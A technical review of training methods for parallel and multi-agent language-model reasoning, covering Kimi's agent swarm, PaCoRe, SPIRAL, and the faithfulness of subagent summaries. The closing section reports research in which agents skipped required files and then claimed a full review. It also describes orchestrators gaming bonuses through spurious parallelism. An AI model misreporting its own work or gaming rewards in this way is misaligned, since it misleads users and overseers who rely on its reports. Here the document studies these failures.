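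The first fork is a sensible division of work, but it's weak evidence of a learned decision, because the orchestrator refers in its reasoning to a file of written instructions to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 megabytes or more. The second fork is less useful. For the one clip Moonshot shows in detail, the orchestrator has already written the full command for the video software, so the subagent only has to run it.

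### Freezing the subagents

Moonshot's training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. For efficiency, Moonshot started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. The update skips everything the subagents write, so their messages are like search results to the orchestrator, which can learn to ask for better ones.

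The researchers froze the subagents partly because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. With a shared outcome reward, one subagent's mistake would count against the good searches of nine others, and a correct answer would reinforce any mistakes made along the way.

Their other reason was stability. If the subagents learned alongside the orchestrator, the same instructions could produce different results after each update, and the orchestrator would have to keep adjusting.

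AsyncThink accepts the credit problem by training both roles with a shared advantage, while *Recursive Agent Optimization* reduces it with separate rewards.

PARL kept the subagents frozen and trained K2.5 only as an orchestrator, so it is misleading to describe the swarm as one model trained to work as a team. Moonshot describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, so the same model can fill every role, with different system prompts making one instance a fact checker and another a physics researcher. K2.5's skill as a subagent comes from the rest of its training, which included reinforcement learning on tasks for a single agent with tools.

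*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on research agents, points out a further problem with training the orchestrator to delegate to an old checkpoint. If the final model plays both roles, it has to delegate to subagents it never trained with. These may be more capable than the old checkpoint, so the orchestrator could divide tasks more finely than it needs to. The paper instead trains both roles together and estimates whether each subagent helped. A helpful subagent can't receive a negative advantage when the team fails, and a harmful one can't receive a positive advantage when the team succeeds. Subagents with no clear effect still learn from the shared outcome.

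### A reward with temporary bonuses

The PARL reward for a run is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

- **r_perf** scores the final result, and is the only part that measures whether the swarm did what the user asked.
- **r_parallel** rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It is there to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself.
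- **r_finish** is the share of subagents that complete their tasks. It counters "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work meaningfully.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training. Moonshot doesn't publish their starting values, their schedule, or the exact formulas for the two bonuses. The following table assumes that both weights start at 0.2, each term ranges from 0 to 1, and a run without subagents earns neither bonus.

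| Run | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ten subagents, correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1 |
| One agent, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Many subagents, few finish, wrong | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Early in training, the orchestrator is rewarded for creating subagents even when the answer is wrong, which encourages it to try forking before it can fork well. By the end, the reward depends only on the result. Like ThreadWeaver's, K2.5's learning rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small bonus isn't scaled up.

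The finish rate is a limited safeguard because an orchestrator could earn both bonuses by creating many subagents with trivial tasks. Using a rate, as *Recursive Agent Optimization* does, at least avoids rewarding each additional success. Reducing the bonus weights to zero removes the incentive, but the model may keep habits it learned while the bonuses applied.

Parallel-R1 forked less and less after its forking bonus ended. In K2.5's training curves, by contrast, the average level of parallelism rises gradually along with accuracy, although Moonshot doesn't report when the bonuses reached zero. K2.5 probably kept forking because its training tasks and step budget still favoured it.

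The researchers wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. Some required searching many independent sources, and others involved several lines of investigation, long documents or large numbers of downloads. The prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel, but an orchestrator that forked would succeed more often on these tasks. They are a good way to teach forking but are less suited to teaching a model when not to fork, which Moonshot says the orchestrator also learns.

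### Counting critical steps

The budget counts critical steps, which apply the idea of a critical path to tool use. A step is roughly one tool call or other interaction with the environment. Moonshot divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents and waits for all of them. The total is

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

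Suppose an orchestrator is comparing the prices of several products. It searches for a list of shops, sends three subagents to investigate them, sends two more to fill gaps, and runs a short program to check the totals.

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the shops | 1 | None | 1 |
| First group | 1 | 8, 12 and 20 | 21 |
| Second group | 1 | 6 and 10 | 11 |
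| Check the totals | 1 | None | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 56 | 34 |

The swarm takes 60 steps in total, but only 34 of them are critical, so it would finish within a budget of 40 critical steps. A single agent doing the same work would skip the two forks and take 58 steps, which would exceed the budget.

Splitting the 20-step task evenly between two subagents would reduce the total to 26 critical steps, because the slowest subagent in that group would then take 12. Adding a redundant subagent that takes 15 steps would leave the total at 34, although an operator would still have to pay for those 15 steps. The budget therefore rewards dividing work evenly but neither rewards nor penalizes extra subagents.

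Critical steps also measure time only roughly. Reading a long document and running a one-line calculation each count as one step, and the count leaves out how long the model thinks between calls.

### What a subagent returns

As in APR, a subagent's failed attempts stay out of the orchestrator's context, and so do the web pages it reads. Suppose 32 subagents each process 50,000 tokens and return 500. Together they process 1.6 million tokens, more than six times K2.5's context window of about 256,000, but add only 16,000 to the orchestrator's context. Subagents can also save longer results to files, as in the video example, and the orchestrator can read those files if it needs more detail.

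*Kimi K2.5* calls this "context sharding" and contrasts it with methods that free space in a single agent's context window once it fills up. One method, discard-all, deletes the entire history when it reaches a set length. Another hides all but the latest tool results. Moonshot argues that a swarm is better because it divides the material in advance instead of discarding some when space runs out. However, a subagent also leaves out most of what it read, so the orchestrator relies on it to keep the right parts and report them accurately.

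Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* adds that independent subagents avoid groupthink because they can reach different conclusions before the orchestrator reconciles them. Isolation stops one subagent from copying another's mistake, but subagents that run on the same model may still make the same mistake separately, much as Parallel-R1's isolated threads often used the same method. The company gives examples but does not report how often its subagents disagree usefully.

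### Accuracy compared with one agent

Moonshot tested the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp consists of difficult questions that require persistent web research. WideSearch requires the model to compile a table of facts from many sources. Its item F1 score combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of required entries that the model found. In-house Swarm Bench covers open-ended web research, bulk downloads, reading over 100 documents at once, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

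| | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, item F1 | 72.7% | Not reported | 79.0% |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | Not reported | 58.3% |

Kimi scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with Agent Swarm and 60.6% as a single agent, a 17.8-point gain that Moonshot emphasises. However, the single agent had no way to free up space in its context window, and any attempt that exceeded the window counted as a failure. Deleting the history when it got too long raised the single agent's score to 74.9%. Comparing the swarm with this version comes closest to isolating the swarm's effect, and gives a gain of 3.5 points.

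Even this comparison doesn't hold computation equal. The swarm's orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each subagent could take 100, so ten subagents could make up to 1,000 tool calls on one question. Moonshot also plots BrowseComp accuracy against critical steps, and the swarm does better than the agent with discard-all on that plot. The plot compares waiting time fairly, but it doesn't account for total computation.

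On WideSearch, the single agent again had no context management, so part of the swarm's 6.3-point lead may come from avoiding the context limit. The gain on the in-house test is larger, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

None of these comparisons measures what PARL itself added. To measure that, Moonshot would need to test how well K2.5 led the swarm before PARL, with the same tools and subagents and only a prompt to guide it. The report contains no such test. This omission matters because a similar control on Countdown accounted for almost all of APR's apparent gain from reinforcement learning.

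### The conditions of the 4.5-fold speed-up

Moonshot's most quoted figure is that the swarm cuts execution time by up to a factor of 4.5. It comes from WideSearch, where Moonshot compared how long the swarm and a single agent took to reach target item F1 scores from 30% to 70%.

As the target rose, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline. The swarm was about three times as fast at the lowest targets and 4.5 times as fast at the highest.

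Unlike an acceleration ratio, this compares the swarm with a separate single-agent run at the same quality. However, 4.5 is the best result on one benchmark, WideSearch, which suits a swarm because each subagent can usually look up its part of the table without waiting for the others.

Moonshot's descriptions also differ on what it measured. The technical report refers to execution time. In the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the company says the swarm reduced the minimum number of critical steps by 3 to 4.5 times, "translating to" a reduction in clock time of up to 4.5 times. If the researchers counted steps and inferred the time, the actual time saved could be smaller, for instance if many simultaneous requests slow each other down. The post also mentions an 80% reduction in running time in internal tests, equivalent to a fivefold speed-up, but the company doesn't describe the tasks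 or the baseline.

The product page Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* omits these conditions and says that the swarm for the next model, K2.6, completes tasks about 4.5 times faster than a single agent. That figure was the maximum in one K2.5 experiment, but the page presents it as typical of K2.6.

### K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released K2.6 on April 20, 2026. According to the launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, the maximum swarm size rose from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The steps are totals for the whole task, so a full swarm would average about 13 steps per subagent, compared with 15 for K2.5. These are the product's limits, and they don't indicate how many subagents or steps the orchestrator usually uses or how many work best.

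K2.6 can also coordinate agents that run on other companies' models and reassign work when one stalls. Moonshot doesn't explain in the launch post how it trained the larger swarm, so it is only a reasonable guess that K2.6 used PARL, the method documented for K2.5.

The available BrowseComp scores make it possible to follow the swarm's advantage over a single agent with context management.

| | One agent with context management | Swarm |
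|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| K2.6 | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| K3 | 91.2% | Not reported |

The swarm's lead over the single agent was 3.5 points for K2.5 and 3.1 for K2.6, while the single agent improved by 8.3 points between the two models. On WideSearch, K2.6 scored 80.8% as a single agent that hid old tool results, slightly above the K2.5 swarm's 79.0%. On these benchmarks, upgrading from K2.5 to K2.6 raised scores more than adding a swarm to K2.5 did.

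K3 followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2% for an agent that compresses its context when it reaches 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with the full window and no context management. Context management had added 14.3 points for K2.5 but added only 0.8 for K3. If a single agent rarely runs out of space, dividing the context among a swarm's agents has less benefit, although the swarm can still save time.

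The launch post gives no swarm score for K3, but it includes an example in which the model used more than 20 subagents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the full document, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined their skills in a single model. This recipe differs from the one documented for K2.5, and it doesn't show whether any teacher learned to lead a swarm.

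Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The swarm results for K2.5 and K2.6 are a poor guide to how well K3.1 Pro delegates, because the underlying model and context length have changed.

Other companies tend to explain publicly how their orchestrators work, but not how they trained them. In a 2025 engineering post on its multi-agent research system, which Moonshot's report cites, Anthropic describes a lead agent that directs parallel subagents and says the team improved their coordination mainly through prompt engineering, but it doesn't describe a training reward for delegation. Microsoft's researchers published AsyncThink's rewards in full, but for a 4-billion-parameter research model rather than a product. A company may train its orchestrators without publishing the method, so the lack of a published method isn't evidence that it relies on prompts alone.

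### SwarmBench: many subagents, less time saved

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 as an orchestrator outside Moonshot's system. It compared ten models on eight tasks, including web research, bulk downloads, competition mathematics and finding the cause of software failures, with 50 examples per task. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and it couldn't see some of the task material. It had to choose its subagents from six smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

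The researchers measured parallel work in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is active. The parallelism gain is

(total time of all model calls + total time of all tool calls) / actual time from start to finish.

The rate and the gain can differ widely. Suppose an orchestrator works alone for 60 seconds and then runs five subagents in parallel for 60 seconds each. The rate is 5, and the gain is (60 + 300) / 120 = 3. If the orchestrator works alone for 240 seconds instead, the rate is still 5, but the gain falls to (240 + 300) / 300 = 1.8.

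K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer subagents at once but saved more time, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of subagents, and that a good orchestrator avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

One might expect this pattern from a model that earned a bonus for creating subagents, but the experiment can't establish the cause. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B also had an unusually high rate. Redundant subagents can raise both the gain and the acceleration ratio.

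K2.5 also had low accuracy, averaging 32.8% over the eight tasks and ranking ninth of the ten orchestrators. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5%. K2.5 came second on the software failures and on a treasure-hunting game, both of which test delegation. But on 50 WideSearch tasks it scored only 12.1%, compared with 38.7% for GPT-5.4.

That is far below the 79.0% that Moonshot reports for its own swarm on WideSearch, but the conditions were very different. In Moonshot's test, K2.5 led subagents based on K2.5 and could search for itself, while in SwarmBench it led weaker, unfamiliar models and had no tools. The result doesn't refute Moonshot's score, but it suggests that how well K2.5 orchestrates depends heavily on its subagents and tools, which fits a training method that kept the subagents fixed.

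SwarmBench also compares a swarm with a single agent at equal cost, which Moonshot's report does not do. Gao and colleagues let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its answer until it had cost as much as a swarm led by the same model. Revising raised the agent's score on writing long texts from 26.2% to 31.3%, but the swarm scored 40.5%. The swarm also did better on reading many documents and on WideSearch, though not on finding the cause of software failures. Its subagents used several models, so some of the advantage may come from that variety rather than from dividing the work.

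## PaCoRe and SPIRAL: fixed forks with a trained merge

When a model learns to fork and merge together, it is hard to tell which skill improves its answers. PaCoRe and SPIRAL fix the fork in advance. Every problem gets a set number of independent attempts with identical instructions, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use them to write one final answer, a step called aggregation. PaCoRe trains only aggregation, while SPIRAL also trains the model to produce attempts that are useful for it.

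### PaCoRe's rounds and messages

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *PaCoRe* to let a model spend far more tokens on a problem than fit in its context window. In the first round, the model makes several attempts in parallel, each ending with a conclusion. A program keeps these conclusions, called messages, and discards the reasoning that came before them. The next round's prompt contains the problem, the messages as numbered "reference responses", and an instruction to analyse them and write a new solution. The last round has one attempt, whose conclusion is the answer.

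| Setting | Attempts in each round | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4, then 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 16, then 1 | 17 |
| High | 32, then 4, then 1 | 37 |

In the high setting, each of the four second-round attempts reads all 32 messages, and the final attempt reads the four that result.

Discarding the reasoning makes this possible. On HMMT 2025, the starting model writes about 48,000 tokens per attempt, so three complete attempts would exceed its limit of 131,072. When the researchers passed along full attempts instead of messages, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

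### Training the model to use its messages

Before this training, when the model wrote code, it often ignored the messages and solved the problem from scratch, which Hu and colleagues call "reasoning solipsism". On math problems, it tended to adopt the most common answer.

The training meant to change this begins with 24 messages for each problem, written by the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 already trained to reason. In each training attempt, the model receives 16 to 24 of these messages and earns a reward that depends only on its own final answer. Training uses proximal policy optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies.

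The choice of problems discourages shortcuts. The researchers kept a math problem only if at least one but fewer than nine of its 24 messages were correct. Copying a random message therefore succeeds at most a third of the time. Solving the problem without the messages initially succeeds about as rarely, because the same model wrote the messages unaided. For code, the limit was 15 of 24. After 250 training steps, the researchers narrowed the selection to problems that the partly trained model solved sometimes but not always, and trained for another 450 steps.

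The filter doesn't completely rule out voting. If eight messages give the correct answer and the other sixteen each give a different wrong one, the correct answer is still the most common.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, found that filtering out all the easy training sets can hurt. They used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter aggregator on sets of eight solutions. On AIME 2025, the untrained aggregator scored 44.9%. Training raised this to 46.1% with only hard sets (those whose most common answer was wrong), 46.7% with no filtering, and 50.0% with one easy set for every two hard ones. Some of their hard sets contained no correct solution, so rewards on them were rare. PaCoRe's filter excludes problems with no correct message, which may be why PaCoRe can do without easy sets.

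### PaCoRe's results

The table compares PaCoRe with its starting model, a vote over 256 of that model's answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5. IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems.

| | Starting model | Vote over 256 | PaCoRe, low | PaCoRe, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.1% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
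| HMMT 2025 | 75.4% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 64.6% | 73.0% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.6% | Not reported | 75.8% | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 9.3% | Not reported | 13.0% | 16.0% | 26.0% |

PaCoRe's low setting compares impressively with voting on HMMT, scoring 3.4 points higher with about 243,000 tokens per problem, while voting used 12.4 million. The abstract emphasises PaCoRe's lead over GPT-5 on the same test, but that lead is less than half a problem out of 30, and PaCoRe used 1.8 million tokens per problem while GPT-5 used 16,000.

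Part of PaCoRe's lead over voting may come from its extra training rather than from aggregation, since the votes use the starting model's answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on PaCoRe's training problems, without messages, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 66.0% to 74.0%. A vote over the trained model's own attempts would be a fairer baseline. Still, better solving alone can't easily explain why accuracy on HMMT rises from 88.1% with four messages to 92.9% with sixteen.

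PaCoRe also makes the user wait longer. In the high setting, an attempt on HMMT averages 1,796,000 / 37 ≈ 48,500 tokens. If attempts are about equally long in every round, three rounds put at least 146,000 tokens on the critical path, three times as many as a single attempt.

Later reports extend the method to other models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines it with a Python tool, and *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) applies the training recipe to a model that also processes images.

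### SPIRAL's two training signals

PaCoRe treats the first round's attempts as given. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains the same model to write both the attempts, which it calls search traces, and the final answer. It calculates one advantage for the search traces and another for the final answer, whereas ThreadWeaver gives every part of a run the same advantage. Both of SPIRAL's advantages depend only on whether final answers are correct, so a search trace gets no reward for being correct itself.

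For each problem, the model writes eight search traces. The program draws four different sets of four traces, and the model writes four final answers from each set. The signals are:

- **For search traces.** A set's score is the share of its four final answers that are correct. Its advantage is that score minus the average score of all the sets. Each trace receives the average advantage of the sets that contain it.
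- **For final answers.** The advantage is the answer's reward (1 or 0) minus the average reward of the answers from the same set. The model therefore gets no credit for answering well merely because it received a good set.

The first signal uses a method from *Poly-EPO* (2026), which rewards a set of attempts as a whole. An earlier version of the idea multiplied correctness by a separate measure of diversity. SPIRAL doesn't need this measure because varied traces receive more reward whenever they lead to better final answers.

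### How a wrong trace earns credit

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. In this invented example, the model writes three traces:

- **Trace A** counts 333 and 200 correctly but forgets the overlap and answers 533.
- **Trace B** subtracts the overlap of 66 but miscounts the multiples of 3 as 330 and answers 464.
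- **Trace C** guesses 500 without useful working.

All three are wrong, so a reward for individual correctness gives each 0. With GRPO, their advantages are also 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose the program forms every pair and the model writes four final answers from each. Given A and B, the model combines A's counts with B's correction and gets three of the four answers right. It gets none right from the other pairs, so the average score is 0.25.

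| Set | Score | Set advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| A and C | 0 | −0.25 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.25 |

Traces A and B each receive (0.50 − 0.25) / 2 = +0.125, and C receives −0.25. Training makes A and B more probable even though both traces reach wrong answers. Among the final answers generated from A and B, each correct one gets an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75.

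This credit is noisy in practice. A SPIRAL trace appears in only two of the four sets on average, so a useless trace can get credit because the other traces in its sets are good. The update also reinforces a whole trace, including B's miscount. If the model solves the problem from scratch while writing the final answer, the traces still get the credit.

### The conditions of SPIRAL's gains

Hamid and colleagues used SPIRAL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model NPR started from, on three collections of math problems. The baseline was the same model trained with GRPO. Both methods had a limit of 98,304 tokens per problem during training, divided into 24 texts of 4,096 tokens for SPIRAL and 12 texts of 8,192 for GRPO.

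SPIRAL's advertised "11× scaling efficiency" comes from a test that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k independent attempts is correct, with no aggregation. An elevenfold gain would mean that SPIRAL needs about one eleventh as many attempts to solve the same share of problems. That is useful when a program can check each attempt, as with computer-checked proofs, but a user without such a checker wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

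The other figure, "15% higher performance", comes from a test of aggregation that uses the procedure from *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025). The model writes eight solutions, combines them in groups of four into new solutions, and repeats. The abstract gives the maximum gain over GRPO as 15%, but the section on this test gives 13.5%, and it is unclear whether either figure is in percentage points.

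SPIRAL and GRPO performed about equally well on single attempts and when voting over several. Together with the first test, this suggests that SPIRAL's traces more often include a correct answer but don't make it the most common one, so the aggregator has to find or rebuild it.

However, the GRPO model had no practice at aggregation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the set reward contributes. Measuring that would require a model trained to aggregate traces from a fixed model, with only the signal for final answers. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such training can help considerably by itself. Their trained aggregator scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.9% for a vote over the same eight solutions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trains one model to write and aggregate solutions, using GRPO, and would be another useful comparison.

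### Choosing an answer or building one

An aggregator can choose the most common answer, find a correct minority answer, repair or combine flawed attempts, or ignore all the attempts and solve the problem again. A correct final answer doesn't show which of these the aggregator did.

Trained aggregators do more than vote. The advantage Zhao and colleagues found was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it disappeared when most solutions agreed. But an aggregator can produce this pattern by choosing well among existing answers, without repairing any. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, measured this directly with a 3-billion-parameter aggregator that read five solutions. On MATH, it answered 79.2% of the problems correctly. Its correct answer matched one of the five solutions on 75.6% of all problems and matched none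 of them on only 3.6%. When the researchers inspected cases without a match across their tests, they found that in most of them a solution had been correct but the program had failed to extract its answer. Their prompt favoured selection, however, because it asked the model to identify a correct answer among the candidates.

Hu and colleagues argue that PaCoRe goes further, because during training the model became more likely to answer correctly when every message it received was wrong. They interpret this as "genuine synthesis". But a model that ignores its messages can also answer correctly in these cases. If one of a problem's 24 messages is correct, the starting model solves the problem about 4% of the time unaided, and a random draw of 16 of those messages has a one-in-three chance of containing no correct one. Accuracy when every message is wrong could therefore rise just because the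 model gets better at solving problems from scratch.

*Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar successes for an aggregator trained by imitation. It was right 5.9% of the time when all four candidates were wrong, but this paper also doesn't compare that rate with the success rate of a fresh attempt.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) made that comparison. The experiment used SPIRAL's starting model, which was prompted but not trained to aggregate, on 472 sets of four solutions to AIME and HMMT problems.

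| Correct solutions in the set | Aggregation | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

With no correct solution to draw on, the aggregator still succeeded 15.5% of the time. A fresh attempt did better, so these successes don't show synthesis, and the wrong solutions hurt on balance. In over 84% of these failures, the aggregator repeated one of the wrong answers. It also wrote only 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it probably did little solving of its own. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy too, so part of the harm may come from the long, distracting prompt.

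The same model can combine partial results when the task makes this easy. Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer is the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong solution. The aggregator solved 76.7% of them, while the model solved none from the problem alone or from the solutions' final answers. Competition solutions are rarely this easy to combine, and training might change how the model handles them. Repeating the fresh-attempt comparison with PaCoRe-8B and the SPIRAL-trained model would show whether reinforcement learning teaches them to build correct answers from wrong attempts or mainly to choose better among the answers they receive.

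## Whether thread summaries are faithful to the threads

PaCoRe passes on each attempt's conclusion and discards the reasoning behind it, so a mistake in a conclusion goes directly into the next round. Any fork whose threads return a short summary instead of their full work has the same weakness. The summary can be inaccurate, leave out something important, or have no effect on the answer.

### Three meanings of faithfulness

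Suppose a parent must decide whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n, and forks a thread to test values. The thread tests 1 to 30, gets a prime each time, and reaches its length limit. The correct answer is no, because n = 40 gives 1,681 = 41 × 41. Here are three possible summaries of the thread.

| Summary | Does it state what the thread found? | Does it include what the parent needs? |
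|---|---|---|
| "The expression is prime for every n." | No | No |
| "Every value tested gave a prime." | Yes | No, because it leaves out where testing stopped |
| "Every n from 1 to 30 gives a prime. Larger values are untested." | Yes | Yes |

A summary is accurate if it matches its thread, even where the thread is wrong. If the thread had wrongly concluded that 1,681 is prime, an accurate summary would repeat the error. Completeness depends on what the parent needs, so the last summary is complete even though it omits thirty calculations.

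Dependence means that the summary affects the parent's answer. After the last summary, the parent might continue from 31 and reach the counterexample at 40. But if it had found before forking that n = 41 gives 41 × 43, it would answer no whichever summary it received, and even a perfect summary wouldn't explain its answer. Dependence can also be harmful, because a parent that relies on the first summary will answer wrongly.

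### What survives the join

| What the parent's context keeps | Systems |
|---|---|
| The full text of each thread | ThreadWeaver, Parason, SPIRAL |
| The full text plus a summary or conclusion | Multiverse, Parallel-R1, Native Parallel Reasoner |
| Only a returned message | APR, AsyncThink, PaCoRe, Kimi's Agent Swarm |

Some agents that work through subtasks one at a time also keep only a message from each. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), an agent calls one tool to start a subtask and another to end it. The second tool rolls the agent's context back to where the subtask began and adds the message.

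If the threads' full text remains available, the parent can correct a bad summary by attending to the lines that contradict it. But it may not, as in the Parallel-R1 example where the summary included a confirmation that neither thread had provided. If only a message remains, the parent has nothing to compare it with. Suppose one thread tests thirty values, another finds a valid proof of a different claim, and both return "always true". The parent's next-token probabilities depend only on its context, so they are identical for the same instructions and message. The parent can't determine which thread did better work by rereading the message. It has to do new work, fork again, or find a conflict with other information it has.

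The work needed to check a child thread's summary depends on what the summary claims. In Pan and colleagues' system, a solution from a child thread is easy to check, but when a child returns none, the parent would have to repeat the search to find out whether the child had missed one.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tests a method in which a model makes several attempts in a row and passes a note from each to the next. On Futoshiki, a number-grid puzzle, a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution got into the notes, and later attempts repeated it.

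In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered entries in an agent's working memory during tasks it had otherwise completed successfully. The agent followed a false plan to the end when they changed the plan just after it was written. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. The study gives no rates for either pattern.

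Like the parent, a person who reads only the merged transcript (the parent's text with the returned messages in it) can't see a thread's abandoned approaches, the evidence against its conclusion, or how much of the task it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their actions and found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. These agents were reporting to a user rather than to a parent, but a child's message is also a report on its own work. An operator can solve the problem for human readers simply by storing the threads' full text, even if the parent never receives it.

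### Rewards that check answers but not summaries

None of the rewards in these systems compares a summary with its thread. The research models are rewarded for correct answers and, in some cases, for format, concurrency, speed or the amount of text in threads.

Kimi K2.5's reward doesn't cover the accuracy of subagents' reports either, although Moonshot acknowledges in *Kimi K2.5* that a correct final answer "does not guarantee flawless subagent execution". The subagents are frozen, so they can't learn to write better reports.

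Two methods for training research agents come closer to rewarding faithful summaries. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a subagent's reward depends on whether its output is in a valid format, whether the main agent's answer is correct, and how well the subagent did its subtask. The score for the subtask could favour faithful reports, but it assesses the subagent's work as a whole.

*From Delegation to Coordination* uses a judge model during training to label each report helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the results its tools returned. A report is harmful if it contains seriously misleading conclusions or unsupported claims. A helpful or harmful label is changed to neutral if the judge's confidence in it is below 0.8.

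A harmful label stops a subagent from getting credit when its team succeeds but adds no penalty, so training neither reinforces nor discourages a misleading report from a successful run. The labels also combine accuracy with usefulness. For example, an accurate report of an inconclusive search is labeled neutral and receives the same update as its team. On BrowseComp, this training raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points compared with giving every subagent the team's advantage. That supports giving credit for individual reports, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking them against the evidence.

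### When an outcome reward favours accuracy

An outcome reward can make summaries more accurate without measuring their accuracy. Suppose a parent thread answers correctly 80% of the time after accurate summaries and 50% of the time after misleading ones. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rollouts with accurate summaries receive 0.3 more on average, so training makes such summaries more likely.

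Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, found that summaries can affect how well coding agents perform. Their agents work through tasks sequentially and summarise their own history when it gets too long. When the researchers kept the working agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. In training, they rewarded summaries only through the task's outcome, because a hand-designed measure of quality might miss which details help the agent continue.

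The pressure is weaker when the parent can recover from a poor summary. Cao and Xie trained a separate summariser without using final answers at all. They took texts that a fixed model had written after reading its full reasoning, then measured how probable the same texts were when the model read a summary instead. For each token, the basic quantity is

log P(token | summary) − log P(token | full reasoning).

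If a token's probability is 0.50 with the full reasoning and 0.25 with the summary, the difference in log probability is log(0.25 / 0.50) ≈ −0.69. The reward is a weighted average of these differences, with positive ones set to zero. It is therefore highest when the summary preserves what the model would have written next.

Fixed programs extracted items from the reasoning and the summary and compared them. Omission was measured by the share of items in the reasoning that the summary kept, and distortion by the share of items in the summary that were missing from the reasoning or inconsistent with it.

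| | Items kept, before | Items kept, after | Bad items, before | Bad items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4-billion-parameter model | 22% | 27% | 29.5% | 6.8% |
| Futoshiki | 33% | 57% | 12.3% | 2.4% |

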